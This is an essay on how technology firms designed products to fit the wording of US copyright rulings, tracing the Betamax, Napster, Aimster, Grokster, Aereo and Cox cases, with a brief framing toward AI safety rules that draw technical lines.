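# Designing technology to the letter of a court ruling: Napster, Grokster, Cablevision, Aereo and Google Books, and what they suggest for AI safety rules

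## Copyright law and the idea of designing to a ruling

The American start-up Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet using thousands of dime-sized antennas, one assigned to each customer who was watching. A single shared antenna would have given customers the same picture. Aereo used individual antennas because a federal appeals court had earlier read the US Copyright Act in a way that seemed to free such a system from the need for a licence. The same court accepted Aereo's design in 2013 in *WNET, Thirteen v. Aereo, Inc*. Judge Denny Chin dissented, saying there was "no technologically sound reason" for the small antennas and calling the system a sham. The Supreme Court rejected the design in 2014.

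Aereo's antennas are an example of a design-around, a technical change that takes a product outside the wording of a rule while the product still does much the same thing for its users. Copyright law leaves engineers considerable room for this. *Inventing Around Copyright* (Burk, 2014) attributes that room to how Congress wrote the statute. Congress attached the owner's rights to technical acts, such as copying or transmitting a work, and then repeatedly amended the text to deal with particular machines. A firm that performs a different technical act, or leaves the act to its customers, may not be liable. Some AI safety laws also draw technical lines, for instance at the amount of computation used to train a model, and the copyright cases are a well-documented record of how firms and judges respond to such lines.

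### The copyright law behind the cases

The Copyright Act of 1976 gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, two of which matter here. The reproduction right covers making copies. The public performance right covers showing or playing the work to the public, including by transmission. A station therefore needs permission to broadcast a film, but a family playing a disc in its living room does not, because that performance is private. The limits of both rights are unclear in places. Kate Manuel (2009), in *Cartoon Network LP v. CSC Holdings, Inc*, a Congressional Research Service report on one of the television cases, points out that a reproduction must last for "more than transitory duration" to count as a copy, and that the Act does not define the phrase.

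A person who copies or publicly performs a work without permission is directly liable for infringement. Secondary liability is responsibility for infringement by others, such as one's users. The Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, which judges developed from general legal principles. One form, vicarious liability, applies to a firm that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringers. Another, contributory liability, applies to a firm that helps them infringe.

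For decades, lower courts held a firm liable for its users' copyright infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.* (2026), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices limited contributory liability to two situations. One is inducement, which means offering a product with the aim, shown by words or acts, that others use it to infringe. The other is supplying a service "tailored to infringement", with no substantial lawful use. A firm's knowledge that some customers infringe is not enough by itself. Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected the older test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had ruled out other theories, such as aiding and abetting, without a meaningful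 explanation. The file-sharing companies of the early 2000s designed their systems under the older test, when a firm's knowledge could decide the case, and their choices are hard to understand without it.

Copyright owners had a practical reason to sue those companies rather than their users. Lemley and Reese (2004), in *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation*, write that Napster, the first big music-sharing service, had 70 million users at its peak, and that taking even a low-stakes copyright case through trial could cost up to $250,000. One suit against the supplier could shut down the whole service. Because these suits targeted suppliers, judges spent much more time on how a product worked than on what any given user had done with it.

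Fair use is the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. A court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens called this an "equitable rule of reason" analysis. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that Congress had assigned no particular weight to any of the four factors. A firm that relies on fair use therefore learns whether it was right only after it has copied the work.

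A wrong guess can be very expensive, because a copyright owner who wins does not have to prove any loss. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), the owner can choose statutory damages, which the court sets between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court counts works, not copies, and treats a compilation as one work.

The *Cox* case shows how damages grow with the number of works. Sony Music and other record companies accused Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, of wilful infringement of 10,017 works. Damages for that many works would be about $7.5 million at $750 each, $300 million at $30,000 and $1.5 billion at $150,000. The jury awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. An appeals court threw out the award and ordered a new assessment, and the U.S. Supreme Court then held that Cox was not contributorily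 liable. The same conduct could therefore lead to a billion-dollar award or no damages, depending on how the law classified it. A start-up that offers 100,000 works risks at least $75 million at the lowest ordinary rate, which few start-ups could pay, so it is not surprising that such firms consult lawyers while they are still designing their products.

### Sony v. Universal and the video recorder

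The most important reassurance for designers came from a dispute over the Betamax, Sony's home video recorder. Its built-in tuner let it record one channel while the television showed another, and its timer let it record while the owner was out. Universal and Disney sued in 1976. They wanted money from Sony and an order to stop it making and selling the machine, but sought nothing from the viewers who made the recordings, so their case against Sony rested on secondary liability.

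In 1978, each side surveyed several hundred owners of the recorder. Both surveys found that most owners used it mainly for time-shifting, or recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. Both also found that a substantial number had built up libraries of tapes. The trial court ruled for Sony, and the appeals court ruled for the studios. The Supreme Court heard argument twice before ruling for Sony, by 5 votes to 4, in January 1984.

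Stevens borrowed the majority's test from patent law, where the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable just because some buyers use it to infringe. Copying equipment, he wrote, "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses." He found that the Betamax passed on two grounds:

- Many owners of programmes had no objection to home recording. Representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified to that effect, and Sony's survey put sports at 7.3% of all Betamax use. Universal and Disney together held well under 10% of television programming, and Stevens would not let them block a machine that other producers welcomed.
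- Time-shifting at home was fair use even where the owner did object. The viewer made no money from it, the broadcaster had already invited the viewer to watch the whole programme free, and the studios could not show any likely harm to their market.

Blackmun and three colleagues disagreed with the majority about fair use. They thought the doctrine exists for people who add something to a work, such as scholars and critics, and that a viewer who tapes a film adds nothing.

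Sony designed the Betamax before any court had ruled on such a machine, so it was not a design-around, and the Court approved it afterward. Later firms could read the opinion before they built anything, and it looked much like a specification.

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the test in advance with a number or a defined act, while a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves judgment to whoever applies it. Fair use is a standard. The *Sony* test is closer to a rule, because it concerns what a product can do, which an engineer can examine in a prototype. If the product has a real lawful use, it doesn't matter under the test what proportion of customers will misuse it or whether the maker could have added a filter or a lock.

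In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, a later case about file-sharing software, Justice Stephen Breyer (2005) made this his main argument for keeping the test unchanged. "Sony's rule is clear," he wrote, so developers could know before launch that selling a product would not bring ruinous damages. He said the test protected photocopiers, MP3 players and internet search engines, but not devices for unscrambling pay television. He counted only a handful of federal appeals decisions on this kind of claim in twenty years, and perhaps fewer than two dozen in the trial courts. He thought that if judges weighed good and bad uses case by case, inventors would not know whether they would be held liable.

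Investors said much the same. The National Venture Capital Association (2005), which represented more than 450 firms, told the Court in its *Grokster* brief that its members relied on a "bright-line rule" and could not plan around "malleable standards". The association was not neutral, since its members financed the kind of company that copyright owners were suing, but its brief is still decent evidence that investors read *Sony* as a fixed boundary.

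That reading was a little generous. Stevens expressly declined to say how much lawful use counts as "substantial". In *Grokster* the studios' own expert classed 75% of the files on the network as infringing and another 15% as likely infringing. Breyer compared the remaining 10% with the roughly 9% of Betamax recordings that owners had authorised, and concluded that the software passed. On the same record, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found the evidence of lawful use too thin to settle the matter.

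Stevens also relied on the fact that Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale. *Rewinding Sony*, a law review article written while the Court was reconsidering the case, argues that a network connection changes this, because the maker can keep redesigning a product after selling it. A company that runs a server for its users is even further from Sony's position, because it may know what they are doing and be able to stop them. The Betamax ruling gave such a company much less protection.

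### Regional courts and the choice of where to launch

*Sony* was a Supreme Court ruling and applied throughout the United States, but most of the rulings that later designers worked from came from lower courts and had a narrower reach. Most federal courts of appeals cover a region called a circuit. An appeals court's holding, the part of its decision that binds later cases, binds only the federal courts in its own circuit, though judges elsewhere may choose to follow it. Manuel made this caveat about the 2008 Second Circuit decision that Aereo later relied on. She noted that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, might well differ from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, on how long a copy must last.

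A firm that can confine its service to one area can launch where precedent is favourable and delay entering places where the law is unfavourable or unknown. Aereo, for example, started in New York City in 2012, inside the Second Circuit. This advantage tends not to last, because a business built on a regional ruling usually wants to expand beyond the region. Copyright owners then sue in other circuits, and disagreement between circuits is one of the most common reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

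### Design-arounds, compliance and concealment

Ordinary compliance achieves the rule's purpose. A streaming company can comply by buying licences or by dropping the programmes it has no licence for, and the copyright owner gets the payment or the control that the right exists to provide. A firm that designs around the rule keeps providing the service to users without giving the owner payment or control, and argues that the law never entitled the owner to either.

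Concealment is different again, because the firm breaks the rule and hides it. Volkswagen did this when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only during the test. A design-around does not need secrecy, and secrecy would usually undermine it. Aereo's defence depended on showing the judges how each antenna served a single viewer. If a firm's legal position would fail once a regulator saw how its product really worked, the firm is concealing something.

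It is harder to say whether an open design-around is also legitimate. The legal scholar Leo Katz used the word "avoision" for conduct that meets a law's wording but defeats its purpose, placing it between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Tax shelters are the familiar example. Burk recounts that Tim Wu extended the idea to software, where a firm may find it cheaper to restructure its technology than to comply with a law or lobby to change it.

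Patent law means to encourage design-arounds, so not every design-around is avoision. A patent's written claims define the invention, and a competitor may build anything that falls outside them. The federal appeals court that hears patent cases has praised designing around patents because it pushes competitors to invent. Trivial changes do not work, since a court can treat an insubstantial variation as though it were the claimed invention.

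Copyright law has no such settled view. Chin thought Aereo's antennas were wasteful and that the engineering served no purpose except to exploit a gap in the Act. Burk is more open to the idea that such engineering may have value of its own. His example is the decentralised file-sharing software that programmers wrote after the courts ruled against Napster. In 2014 Netflix was researching similar technology to deliver films it had paid for.

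## Napster: liability for a central index

Napster kept a searchable list of song files on its own servers but never held the songs. In February 2001 a federal appeals court decided that running the list, and doing too little to remove infringing entries, probably made the company liable for its users' copying. The programmers who wrote decentralised file-sharing software after Napster were reacting to this ruling.

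### How the service worked

Napster, released in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs were MP3 files, a compressed format that travels quickly over the internet, and users could make them from ordinary CDs. Judge Robert Beezer (2001), in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*, set out the process in his opinion for the Ninth Circuit:

1. A user installed Napster's free program, registered a user name, and saved songs in a shared folder under any file names the user liked.
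2. When the user logged on, the program checked that the files were in MP3 format and sent their names to Napster's servers. The files stayed where they were. The servers added the names to a central index, which covered only the users online at that moment.
3. Another user typed in an artist or a song title. A Napster server compared those words with the file names in the index and sent back a list of matches.
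4. When that user chose a file, the server supplied the internet address of the computer holding it. The two computers then connected directly, and one copied the song from the other.

Engineers call this kind of direct transfer peer-to-peer. Earlier music-sharing sites had kept the songs on central servers, and record companies successfully argued that the copies on those servers infringed. Wendy Seltzer writes in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* that Napster "claimed both technical and legal innovation", because it left all the copying to users. It is hard to tell how much of the design came from legal advice, since leaving storage and transfer to users also saved money. No court had yet ruled on a service of this kind, so Napster, unlike Aereo later, was not designing around a ruling.

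The design did give Napster some protection. The record companies accused it only of contributory and vicarious infringement, which are forms of secondary liability, and not of copying anything itself. Napster also had a defence to those claims in *Sony v. Universal*, the Betamax case. It argued that its service, like the video recorder, had lawful uses. Users could sample a song before buying it or access music they already owned on CD from another computer, and some artists were happy to have their songs shared.

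### The ruling of February 2001

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, had granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, in July 2000. The appeal was about whether the record companies were likely enough to win to justify it.

The plaintiffs first had to show that Napster's users were infringing, because there is no secondary liability without a direct infringer. Patel had found that as many as 87% of the files on Napster might be under copyright, and that the record companies might own or administer more than 70%. Beezer agreed that users who downloaded the songs infringed the reproduction right, and that users who listed files in the index for others to copy infringed the distribution right.

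The court rejected Napster's fair use defence. The record companies' free samples lasted 30 to 60 seconds or expired, whereas Napster users kept the whole song. The defence also failed for users who already owned the CD, because listing a song on Napster made it available to millions of strangers, unlike taping a programme on a Betamax to watch at home.

#### Contributory liability

The older test, which still applied, required knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it. Beezer accepted much of Napster's argument about knowledge. He said he had to follow *Sony*, and would not presume that a company knew of infringement just because its technology made infringement possible. He also faulted Patel for considering only how people were using Napster, and not what else the system could do.

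But the manufacturer in *Sony* knew only in a general way that some buyers might misuse its machines, while Napster knew about particular files because the record industry's trade association had told it of more than 12,000. Napster said it had removed the users who offered them, but the songs were still available. Patel also cited a document in which co-founder Sean Parker mentioned "the need to remain ignorant" of users' real names and internet addresses because they were trading pirated music.

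Under Beezer's rule for online services, an operator contributes to infringement if it learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it. An operator without such information is not liable merely because its system allows people to exchange copyrighted works.

He spent less time on material contribution. Napster's servers found the songs and connected users to each other, so Napster provided "the site and facilities" for infringement. He took that phrase from an earlier case about a swap meet where vendors sold counterfeit recordings.

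#### Vicarious liability

Beezer held that the *Sony* defence did not apply to vicarious liability, which depended on whether Napster had a financial interest in the infringement and could control it. Napster charged its users nothing, but he found a direct financial interest because its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more music attracted more of them. Napster also had some control, because its website reserved the right to close any account for any reason. Beezer wrote that a company with that power must use it "to its fullest extent" to avoid vicarious liability.

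He did think that Patel had overestimated how much Napster could police. Its right and ability to do so was "cabined by the system's current architecture", because the software checked that files were in the right format but did not read their contents. Napster could, however, search its index as easily as any user could. Although users sometimes misspelled names, the names had to be roughly right for anyone to find the songs.

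The remark about architecture may be the most important passage in the opinion for a designer. Under it, a company's duty to police its users depends on the system it has chosen to build, so a firm that can see more of its users' activity has more to police. Beezer did not say that a firm must build a system that lets it see any of that activity.

### The injunction and the filter

Beezer sent the injunction back to Patel because her first version made Napster alone responsible for keeping the record companies' music off the system. He wanted copyright owners to notify Napster first. Napster would then have to police the system as far as its design allowed.

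Patel issued the new order on 5 March 2001. Its terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (2001), the version of the order for parallel suits by the band Metallica and the rapper Dr. Dre. For each work, the copyright owners had to supply the title, the artist or composer, at least one file name found on Napster, and a certification of their rights. Napster then had three business days to keep such files out of the index, and had to check the names of each user's files when the user logged on. Both sides had to look for variant spellings. Patel recognised that a file disappeared from the system when the user sharing it logged off, and that the next user might give the same song another name. She wrote that an order would be "illusory" if it depended on copyright owners listing every file.

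The filter checked names, so users soon got around it by changing them. They shared "John Llennon" and "Hey 2 Jude", and some used another company's program that put names into Pig Latin. This was much like a design-around, since users changed what the filter tested and went on sharing the same songs.

Napster's reports to the court show how fast the work grew. In the first, a week after the order, Napster said it had entered about 26,000 artist-and-title pairs. In the third, dated 3 April, it reported a total of 311,504 pairs and about 1.7 million file names (Napster, 2001). It had hired 15 people to look for variants, a task that occupied about 30% of its workforce, and was paying $750,000 for six months' use of a database of misspellings. The number of songs offered by the average user had fallen by more than half, from 220.

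These figures come from Napster, which was defending itself against an accusation of non-compliance. The record companies had reported finding more than 70% of their works just by searching for the correct artist and title. Napster replied that its newest filter, which blocked the searches themselves, had cut that share to zero.

Napster also complained that it was blocking too much. It estimated that about 10% of the roughly eight million file names one group of record companies had sent it were attached to the wrong work. One notice for the Beach Boys' "Fun, Fun, Fun" listed "Sex on the Beach" by the Venga Boys, which a user had saved in a folder called "fun stuff". Some artists who wanted their music on Napster found it blocked.

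The record companies wanted Napster to examine the files themselves. One method was to compare checksums, short codes computed from a file's exact contents. Napster objected that every new copy made from a CD could produce a different code. Metallica's notice, which contained 470,846 codes for about 96 songs, supported this objection. Another method was audio fingerprinting, which recognises the sound of a recording. Napster called this "more a theoretical solution than a commercially practicable one". It also argued that Beezer had limited its duty to file names, since its system read nothing else.

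By the summer Napster was installing a fingerprinting filter, so its April account of what was practical looks too pessimistic. It switched off file transfers while it worked on the new filter, and by 2 July the service was down.

### The shutdown order and the 2002 appeal

On 11 July, in a closed hearing, Patel ordered Napster to keep file transfers off until it satisfied her that the filter worked. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* reported that Napster was blocking 99.4%, and that music industry monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, or about 0.02%. The two percentages evidently measure different things, probably the share of infringing files that the filter caught and the share of the remaining files that infringed. Napster's lawyer said that no system run by people would ever reach zero, but Patel was not persuaded.

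Her position seems less harsh given the size of Napster's network, where even a small error rate could let through many songs. Napster had admitted earlier in the case that its users might transfer as many as 10,000 files a second. If 0.02% of transfers at that rate had been infringing, the filter would have let through about two songs every second. The actual number could have been higher, because a popular song that slipped through would attract more than its share of downloads, or lower, because Napster had lost many users by then.

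The appeals court lifted the shutdown order on 18 July in a two-sentence order. According to Pollstar's *Napster Can Go Back Online*, the record industry stressed that this was only temporary, until the court heard full argument. After hearing argument in December, the court upheld both the March injunction and the shutdown in *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002).

Napster relied heavily on Beezer's earlier remark about architecture, arguing that a filter that analyzed the music itself went beyond what its system had been able to do. Beezer answered that the new filter still worked by searching files listed in the index, which Napster had always been able to police, and that a judge may update an injunction when the first method fails. He also read Patel's demand for zero infringement more narrowly than Napster did, as covering only works for which owners had given proper notice. For those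 works, Napster had to do "everything feasible".

The limit was therefore weaker than it had looked in 2001. Napster could not keep the index and check it with a poor tool when a better one existed. But Beezer still based the duty on the index, and he did not order Napster to create a new power over users. Lemley and Reese later wrote that the case shut down what was then the largest forum for sharing music online.

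### What a successor could learn from the ruling

An engineer planning a new service in 2001 could go through the opinion and ask which of Napster's features had counted against it.

| Ground of liability | What Napster had | What a successor could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of specific infringing files | Notices from owners, and an index in which to look for the files | Any list of users' files that the company can see |
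| Material contribution | Servers that ran searches and put users in touch | Search and connection services run by the company |
| Right and ability to supervise | Power to close accounts and remove names from the index | Accounts, log-ins and any other means of blocking a user |
| Financial benefit | Growth in users, attracted by the music | Very little, if the company hopes to make money |

The index matters most because it supports the first three grounds. Copyright owners can send any company letters about infringing files, but Beezer's test for contributory liability also required a failure to act, and a company with no index and no power to block users cannot act on those letters. The financial ground is much harder to avoid, but it doesn't create vicarious liability without control.

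Lawyers soon gave developers this kind of advice openly. Fred von Lohmann, an attorney at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, ended his primer *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law* (2003) with twelve specific strategies for people building such systems.

But the Ninth Circuit had left several questions open. Both opinions concerned a preliminary injunction, so Beezer decided only that the record companies were likely to win. He did not say how much lawful use would protect a company that lacked specific knowledge. He also left for trial whether Napster could use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields some internet services from damages if they meet conditions such as removing infringing material after notice. It was unclear whether the Act covered a service like Napster, and whether Napster had adopted a proper copyright policy in time.

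He also did not consider a company that had removed its index and its controls to escape liability. Parker's document suggested that evidence of such a motive could hurt a defendant, but Patel had used the document only to show what Napster knew. The next case raised the question of whether the motive could itself make a company liable when it did not know of particular files and could not control its users.

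## Grokster and later file-sharing services: removing knowledge and control

Napster lost because it could use its index to see which songs its users were sharing and to remove them. Later services tried to avoid having that knowledge, that control, or both. Aimster kept a central server but encrypted users' communications so that it could say it did not know what they were copying. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that found songs without using the companies' own servers, so they had no index to search and could not block users. Aimster lost in 2003. Grokster and StreamCast won twice in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 because of what they had said and planned.

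### Where the new designs came from

Programmers at Nullsoft, a company owned by AOL, released the first Gnutella program in March 2000, so its design can't have been a response to the Napster ruling of February 2001. Each computer on a Gnutella network lists only its own files, and nobody holds an overall index. The user's computer sends a search to the computers connected to it, which pass it on to others, and any matches come back to the user. The drawback is that a search may never reach the computer that has the file.

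Aimster appeared in August 2000, a month after the trial judge's first order against Napster. KaZaA, a Dutch company, launched its FastTrack network in March 2001. FastTrack's design falls between Napster's and Gnutella's, because it has indexes but keeps them on users' computers. The software turns users' computers that are fast enough into "supernodes". Each supernode keeps a temporary list of the files on the computers connected to it, answers searches from that list, and can forward searches to other supernodes. KaZaA licensed the technology to Grokster and, at first, to StreamCast, which used it in a program named Morpheus.

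FastTrack came out only weeks after the ruling, so its engineers must have done most of the work before it. But the record companies had sued Napster in December 1999, and anyone building a music-sharing service after that knew the index was in dispute.

StreamCast later moved from FastTrack to Gnutella. Judge Sidney Thomas, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's 2004 opinion in *Grokster*, attributed the move to a licensing dispute with KaZaA, so StreamCast reached the most decentralised design for a commercial reason. A footnote to the Supreme Court's 2005 opinion, published on FindLaw, provides better evidence of a design-around. According to the footnote, there was some evidence that Grokster and StreamCast had once run their own supernodes, with indexes of users' files, though the versions in dispute did not depend on them. If the companies gave up those supernodes because of the Napster ruling,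 that was a design-around in the strict sense, but the Court did not look into whether they had done so.

### Aimster and wilful blindness

Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, described Aimster as a service that worked on top of instant messaging, mainly AOL's. Users could register under any name and swap files with the users they chose as "buddies" when both were online. Users who chose no buddies could swap with everybody. For each search request, Aimster's server searched the files that online users were willing to share and instructed the computer holding the song to send it. Aimster's software encrypted the file on the sender's computer and decrypted it on the recipient's.

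This was close to Napster's arrangement, with encryption added. The owner, John Deep, argued that the encryption kept him from knowing which songs his users copied, and that contributory liability requires knowledge. Aimster openly promoted its software partly as a way to avoid legal trouble. Posner cited a Washington Post article from 25 February 2001, less than two weeks after the Napster ruling, whose headline reported Aimster's claim that its software "skirts legal quagmire". A trial judge in Illinois granted a preliminary injunction that shut the service down, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the injunction on 30 June 2003.

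"Willful blindness is knowledge, in copyright law," Posner wrote, as it is in the law generally. A person is willfully blind if they strongly suspect wrongdoing and take steps to avoid learning the details. Posner compared Deep to a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the hood of his car during a sale so he could deny knowing about it. The encryption hurt Aimster because Posner took it as a sign that Deep already suspected what he would find.

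Posner did not want to endanger encryption in general. AOL was testing an encrypted version of its own messaging service, and some industries and government agencies wanted one. He said that such a service is not liable just because some customers use it to infringe, but that a firm cannot use encryption to escape liability it would otherwise have.

Aimster would have been liable even without it, for several reasons. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples of what to share, including songs that the record companies had already complained about. Its only income came from Club Aimster, which charged $4.95 a month for one-click downloads of the 40 songs most popular with members, and these were always under copyright. Posner thought of five ways in which people might use the service lawfully, such as sharing songs by new bands that wanted the publicity, but Aimster had produced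 no evidence that anyone had ever used it in any of these ways. He contrasted a shop that sells slinky dresses, knowing that some of its customers are prostitutes, with a massage parlour whose staff sell only sex, and considered only the parlour's owner an accomplice.

Posner then added a test stricter than *Sony*'s. A service with substantial infringing uses, even if it also had lawful ones, would have to show that eliminating or greatly reducing the infringement would be disproportionately costly. Aimster had not shown that hiding users' activity from itself added much value or saved much money. Ten years later, Chin similarly asked what purpose Aereo's antennas served apart from their effect on the lawsuit.

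No other appeals court had gone so far. Posner also disagreed with Beezer's view that knowledge of specific infringing uses was enough for contributory liability, so by mid-2003 designers had different guidance from the two circuits. He had doubts about the record companies' case for vicarious liability but did not decide the point.

### Grokster's victories in 2003 and 2004

Grokster and StreamCast had given up much more control than Aimster. A group of film studios, record companies, songwriters and music publishers sued them in Los Angeles. In April 2003 Judge Stephen Wilson ruled for both companies without a trial. He found that if they closed and switched off every computer they controlled, their users could carry on sharing "with little or no interruption". His ruling covered only the current versions of the software. He left aside earlier versions and the companies' other past conduct,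 which later proved important.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2004. Judge Thomas applied the tests from the Napster case and found that the companies lacked almost everything that had made Napster liable:

- On knowledge, the copyright owners had sent notices about infringing files, 8 million of them by the Supreme Court's later account. Thomas held the notices irrelevant, because they arrived when the companies were doing nothing to help the copying and could do nothing to stop it.
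- On material contribution, the users' own computers formed the network and held the indexes, so the companies did not supply the "site and facilities" for infringement.
- On control, Grokster's terms reserved a right to terminate users, but the program had no log-in. Short of forcing everyone to upgrade or trying to block internet addresses, Grokster could not shut anyone out.

The companies sold advertising, so they did not dispute that they had a direct financial benefit, the remaining element of vicarious liability, but this could not make them liable without control. Thomas also accepted that the software had real lawful uses. For example, the band Wilco had released an album free through file-sharing networks after its record company rejected the album, and the resulting attention won the band a new contract.

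Thomas acknowledged that the companies might be trying to become the "next Napster", but wrote that the technology was "not simply a tool engineered to get around" the Napster rulings, since it also made lawful distribution cheaper. The companies had so far succeeded in designing around those rulings, at least in the western states.

### The Supreme Court's inducement rule

On 27 June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the Ninth Circuit's judgment. Justice David Souter faulted the lower court's reading of *Sony* rather than its understanding of the software. *Sony* stops a judge from presuming bad intent merely because a company designed or sold a product that people can misuse, but the judge may still consider other evidence of what the company intended.

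Under Souter's rule, a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. The copyright owner must prove that object from the company's clear statements or other active steps to encourage infringement, and must also show that users actually infringed. The company's knowledge that customers infringe is not enough by itself, but once the object is proven, the device's lawful uses are no defence.

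Widespread infringement was easy to show. A statistician working for the copyright owners estimated that nearly 90% of the files available on FastTrack were copyrighted works, close to the 87% in the Napster case. The companies disputed his methods, and Souter conceded that a count of available files is weak evidence of which ones people download. But people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software and shared billions of files a month, and the companies admitted that most downloads infringed.

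Souter singled out three kinds of evidence of intent:

- Both companies went after Napster's users. StreamCast gave away a program compatible with Napster's in order to collect e-mail addresses and promote Morpheus. One executive wrote that StreamCast would be ready to "capture the flood" of 32 million users if a court shut Napster down. A proposed advertisement asked, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?"
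- Neither company tried to build a filter. StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and blocked the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network. Grokster e-mailed warnings to some users but never stopped anyone from sharing.
- Both companies earned more from advertising as use of the software grew, and most of that use was infringing. Souter said this would prove nothing alone, but it fitted the rest of the record.

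The Court relied mostly on the first kind of evidence. StreamCast's chief technology officer had written, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued," because a lawsuit would bring publicity. The evidence against Grokster was thinner: a name that echoed Napster's, a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted music, and hidden codes that steered web searches for "Napster" to its site. Some of StreamCast's advertisements may never have run, but Souter thought they still showed what the company wanted.

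Souter limited the second kind of evidence in a footnote that later became important. He wrote that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses. Such a ruling "would tread too close to the Sony safe harbor". A developer therefore had no general duty to filter, and the lack of a filter could only strengthen a case for bad intent that already rested on other evidence.

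Grokster and StreamCast argued that their early promotions were irrelevant because the lower courts had ruled only on the current software. Souter answered in another footnote that when a company intends and encourages infringement, distributing the tool is itself part of the wrong. A company that had encouraged infringement could not expect to make that history irrelevant by releasing a cleaner version.

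#### Whether the design alone would have passed

Souter did not decide whether the companies would have been liable if they had released the software without encouraging infringement. Six justices addressed that question and split three to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Anthony Kennedy joined Ginsburg, while Stevens and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined Breyer.

Ginsburg objected that much of the evidence of lawful use was second-hand. Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive, for example, had welcomed the sharing of its historic films, but said under questioning that he did not know of anyone who had downloaded one with these programs. She also pointed out that a large number of lawful files could still be a tiny share of the total. The studios' expert had said only that he had too little information to classify 10% of the files, not that they were lawful.

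Breyer counted that 10% as lawful but admitted that so low a figure might not be enough if it never grew. He expected it to grow as people used file-sharing for photographs, licensed films and broadcasters' archives. He also doubted that judges could tell what a filter could achieve. The studios said filtering was easy, Grokster said it was not, and several apparently disinterested computer scientists agreed with Grokster. Under *Sony*, a judge did not have to decide who was right. Breyer said he wanted to protect technology in general and had no particular concern for "the Groksters of this world".

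So the Court did not decide whether the architecture itself was legal. A company with identical software and no incriminating e-mails might have won or lost, depending on which group of three justices gained two more votes.

Wu (2005), in *The Copyright Paradox*, criticised the Court for avoiding that question. He argued that judges applying *Sony* should weigh a technology's costs and benefits, but that in *Grokster* the Court punished two disreputable firms for their motives. He compared this with American antitrust law in the 1960s, when courts blocked mergers because the companies' purposes looked aggressive, without asking whether consumers would suffer. Antitrust lawyers later abandoned that approach, partly because behaviour that looks bad is sometimes just competition. Wu accepted that the result in *Grokster* was defensible on the facts and politically shrewd, but he worried about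 using the decision as a model.

An intent test is harder to design around, because moving an index doesn't change a company's motive. But it works best against careless companies, since a company whose lawyers had read the opinion could keep the same architecture and stop mentioning Napster.

### What happened after 2005

Grokster closed in November 2005, accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $50 million. StreamCast continued to fight the case. In September 2006 Wilson, who had ruled for StreamCast three years earlier, found it liable for inducement, and in 2007 he ruled that it had to filter infringing files while keeping the software's lawful functions. Companies had no general duty to filter, but a court could still require filtering once it had found that a company intended to encourage infringement.

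LimeWire, a New York company whose program also used Gnutella, carried on until 2010, when Judge Kimba Wood found it liable for inducement in *Arista Records v. Lime Group*. The company had asked users to confirm that they would not infringe, and it had offered a filter that users had to switch on, but Wood did not regard these as meaningful efforts to reduce infringement. LimeWire later settled with the record companies for $105 million.

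Unlike LimeWire, the website isoHunt kept a central index. It collected torrent files, which tell BitTorrent file-sharing software how to find and assemble the pieces of a larger file such as a film. Its operator, Gary Fung, could search and edit the index, as Napster could with its own. In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit applied Souter's rule to services as well as products and held Fung liable for inducement, the same ground on which LimeWire had lost. The court relied partly on his requests for torrents of current box-office hits and his help to users who wanted to find or play copyrighted films. Fung closed the site that October under a $110 million settlement.

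These victories may not have achieved much for copyright owners. The legal scholar Rebecca Giblin studied a decade of such lawsuits in *Code Wars* (2011) and concluded that they had not reduced the number, variety or availability of file-sharing programs. She argues that the law carried over assumptions from physical products. A video recorder factory is expensive to build, and its owner wants a profit and will stop if the risk becomes too high. But a few programmers can write file-sharing software cheaply and give it away with its code, without running a business that a court could close.

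Some evidence on use, as opposed to availability, points the other way. Breyer cited surveys in which the number of Americans downloading music files fell from about 35 million to 23 million in the year after the record industry began suing individual users in September 2003. Another survey found that the share of downloaders using paid services rose from 24% to 43% in a year. Both changes came before the *Grokster* decision, so the decision did not cause them, and cheap legal music may explain them as much as the lawsuits do. File-sharing also continued. According to evidence from the *Cox* litigation that Ochoa describes, it still made up 13% of traffic on the network of Cox, a large internet provider.

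### Cox v. Sony and the end of the knowledge test

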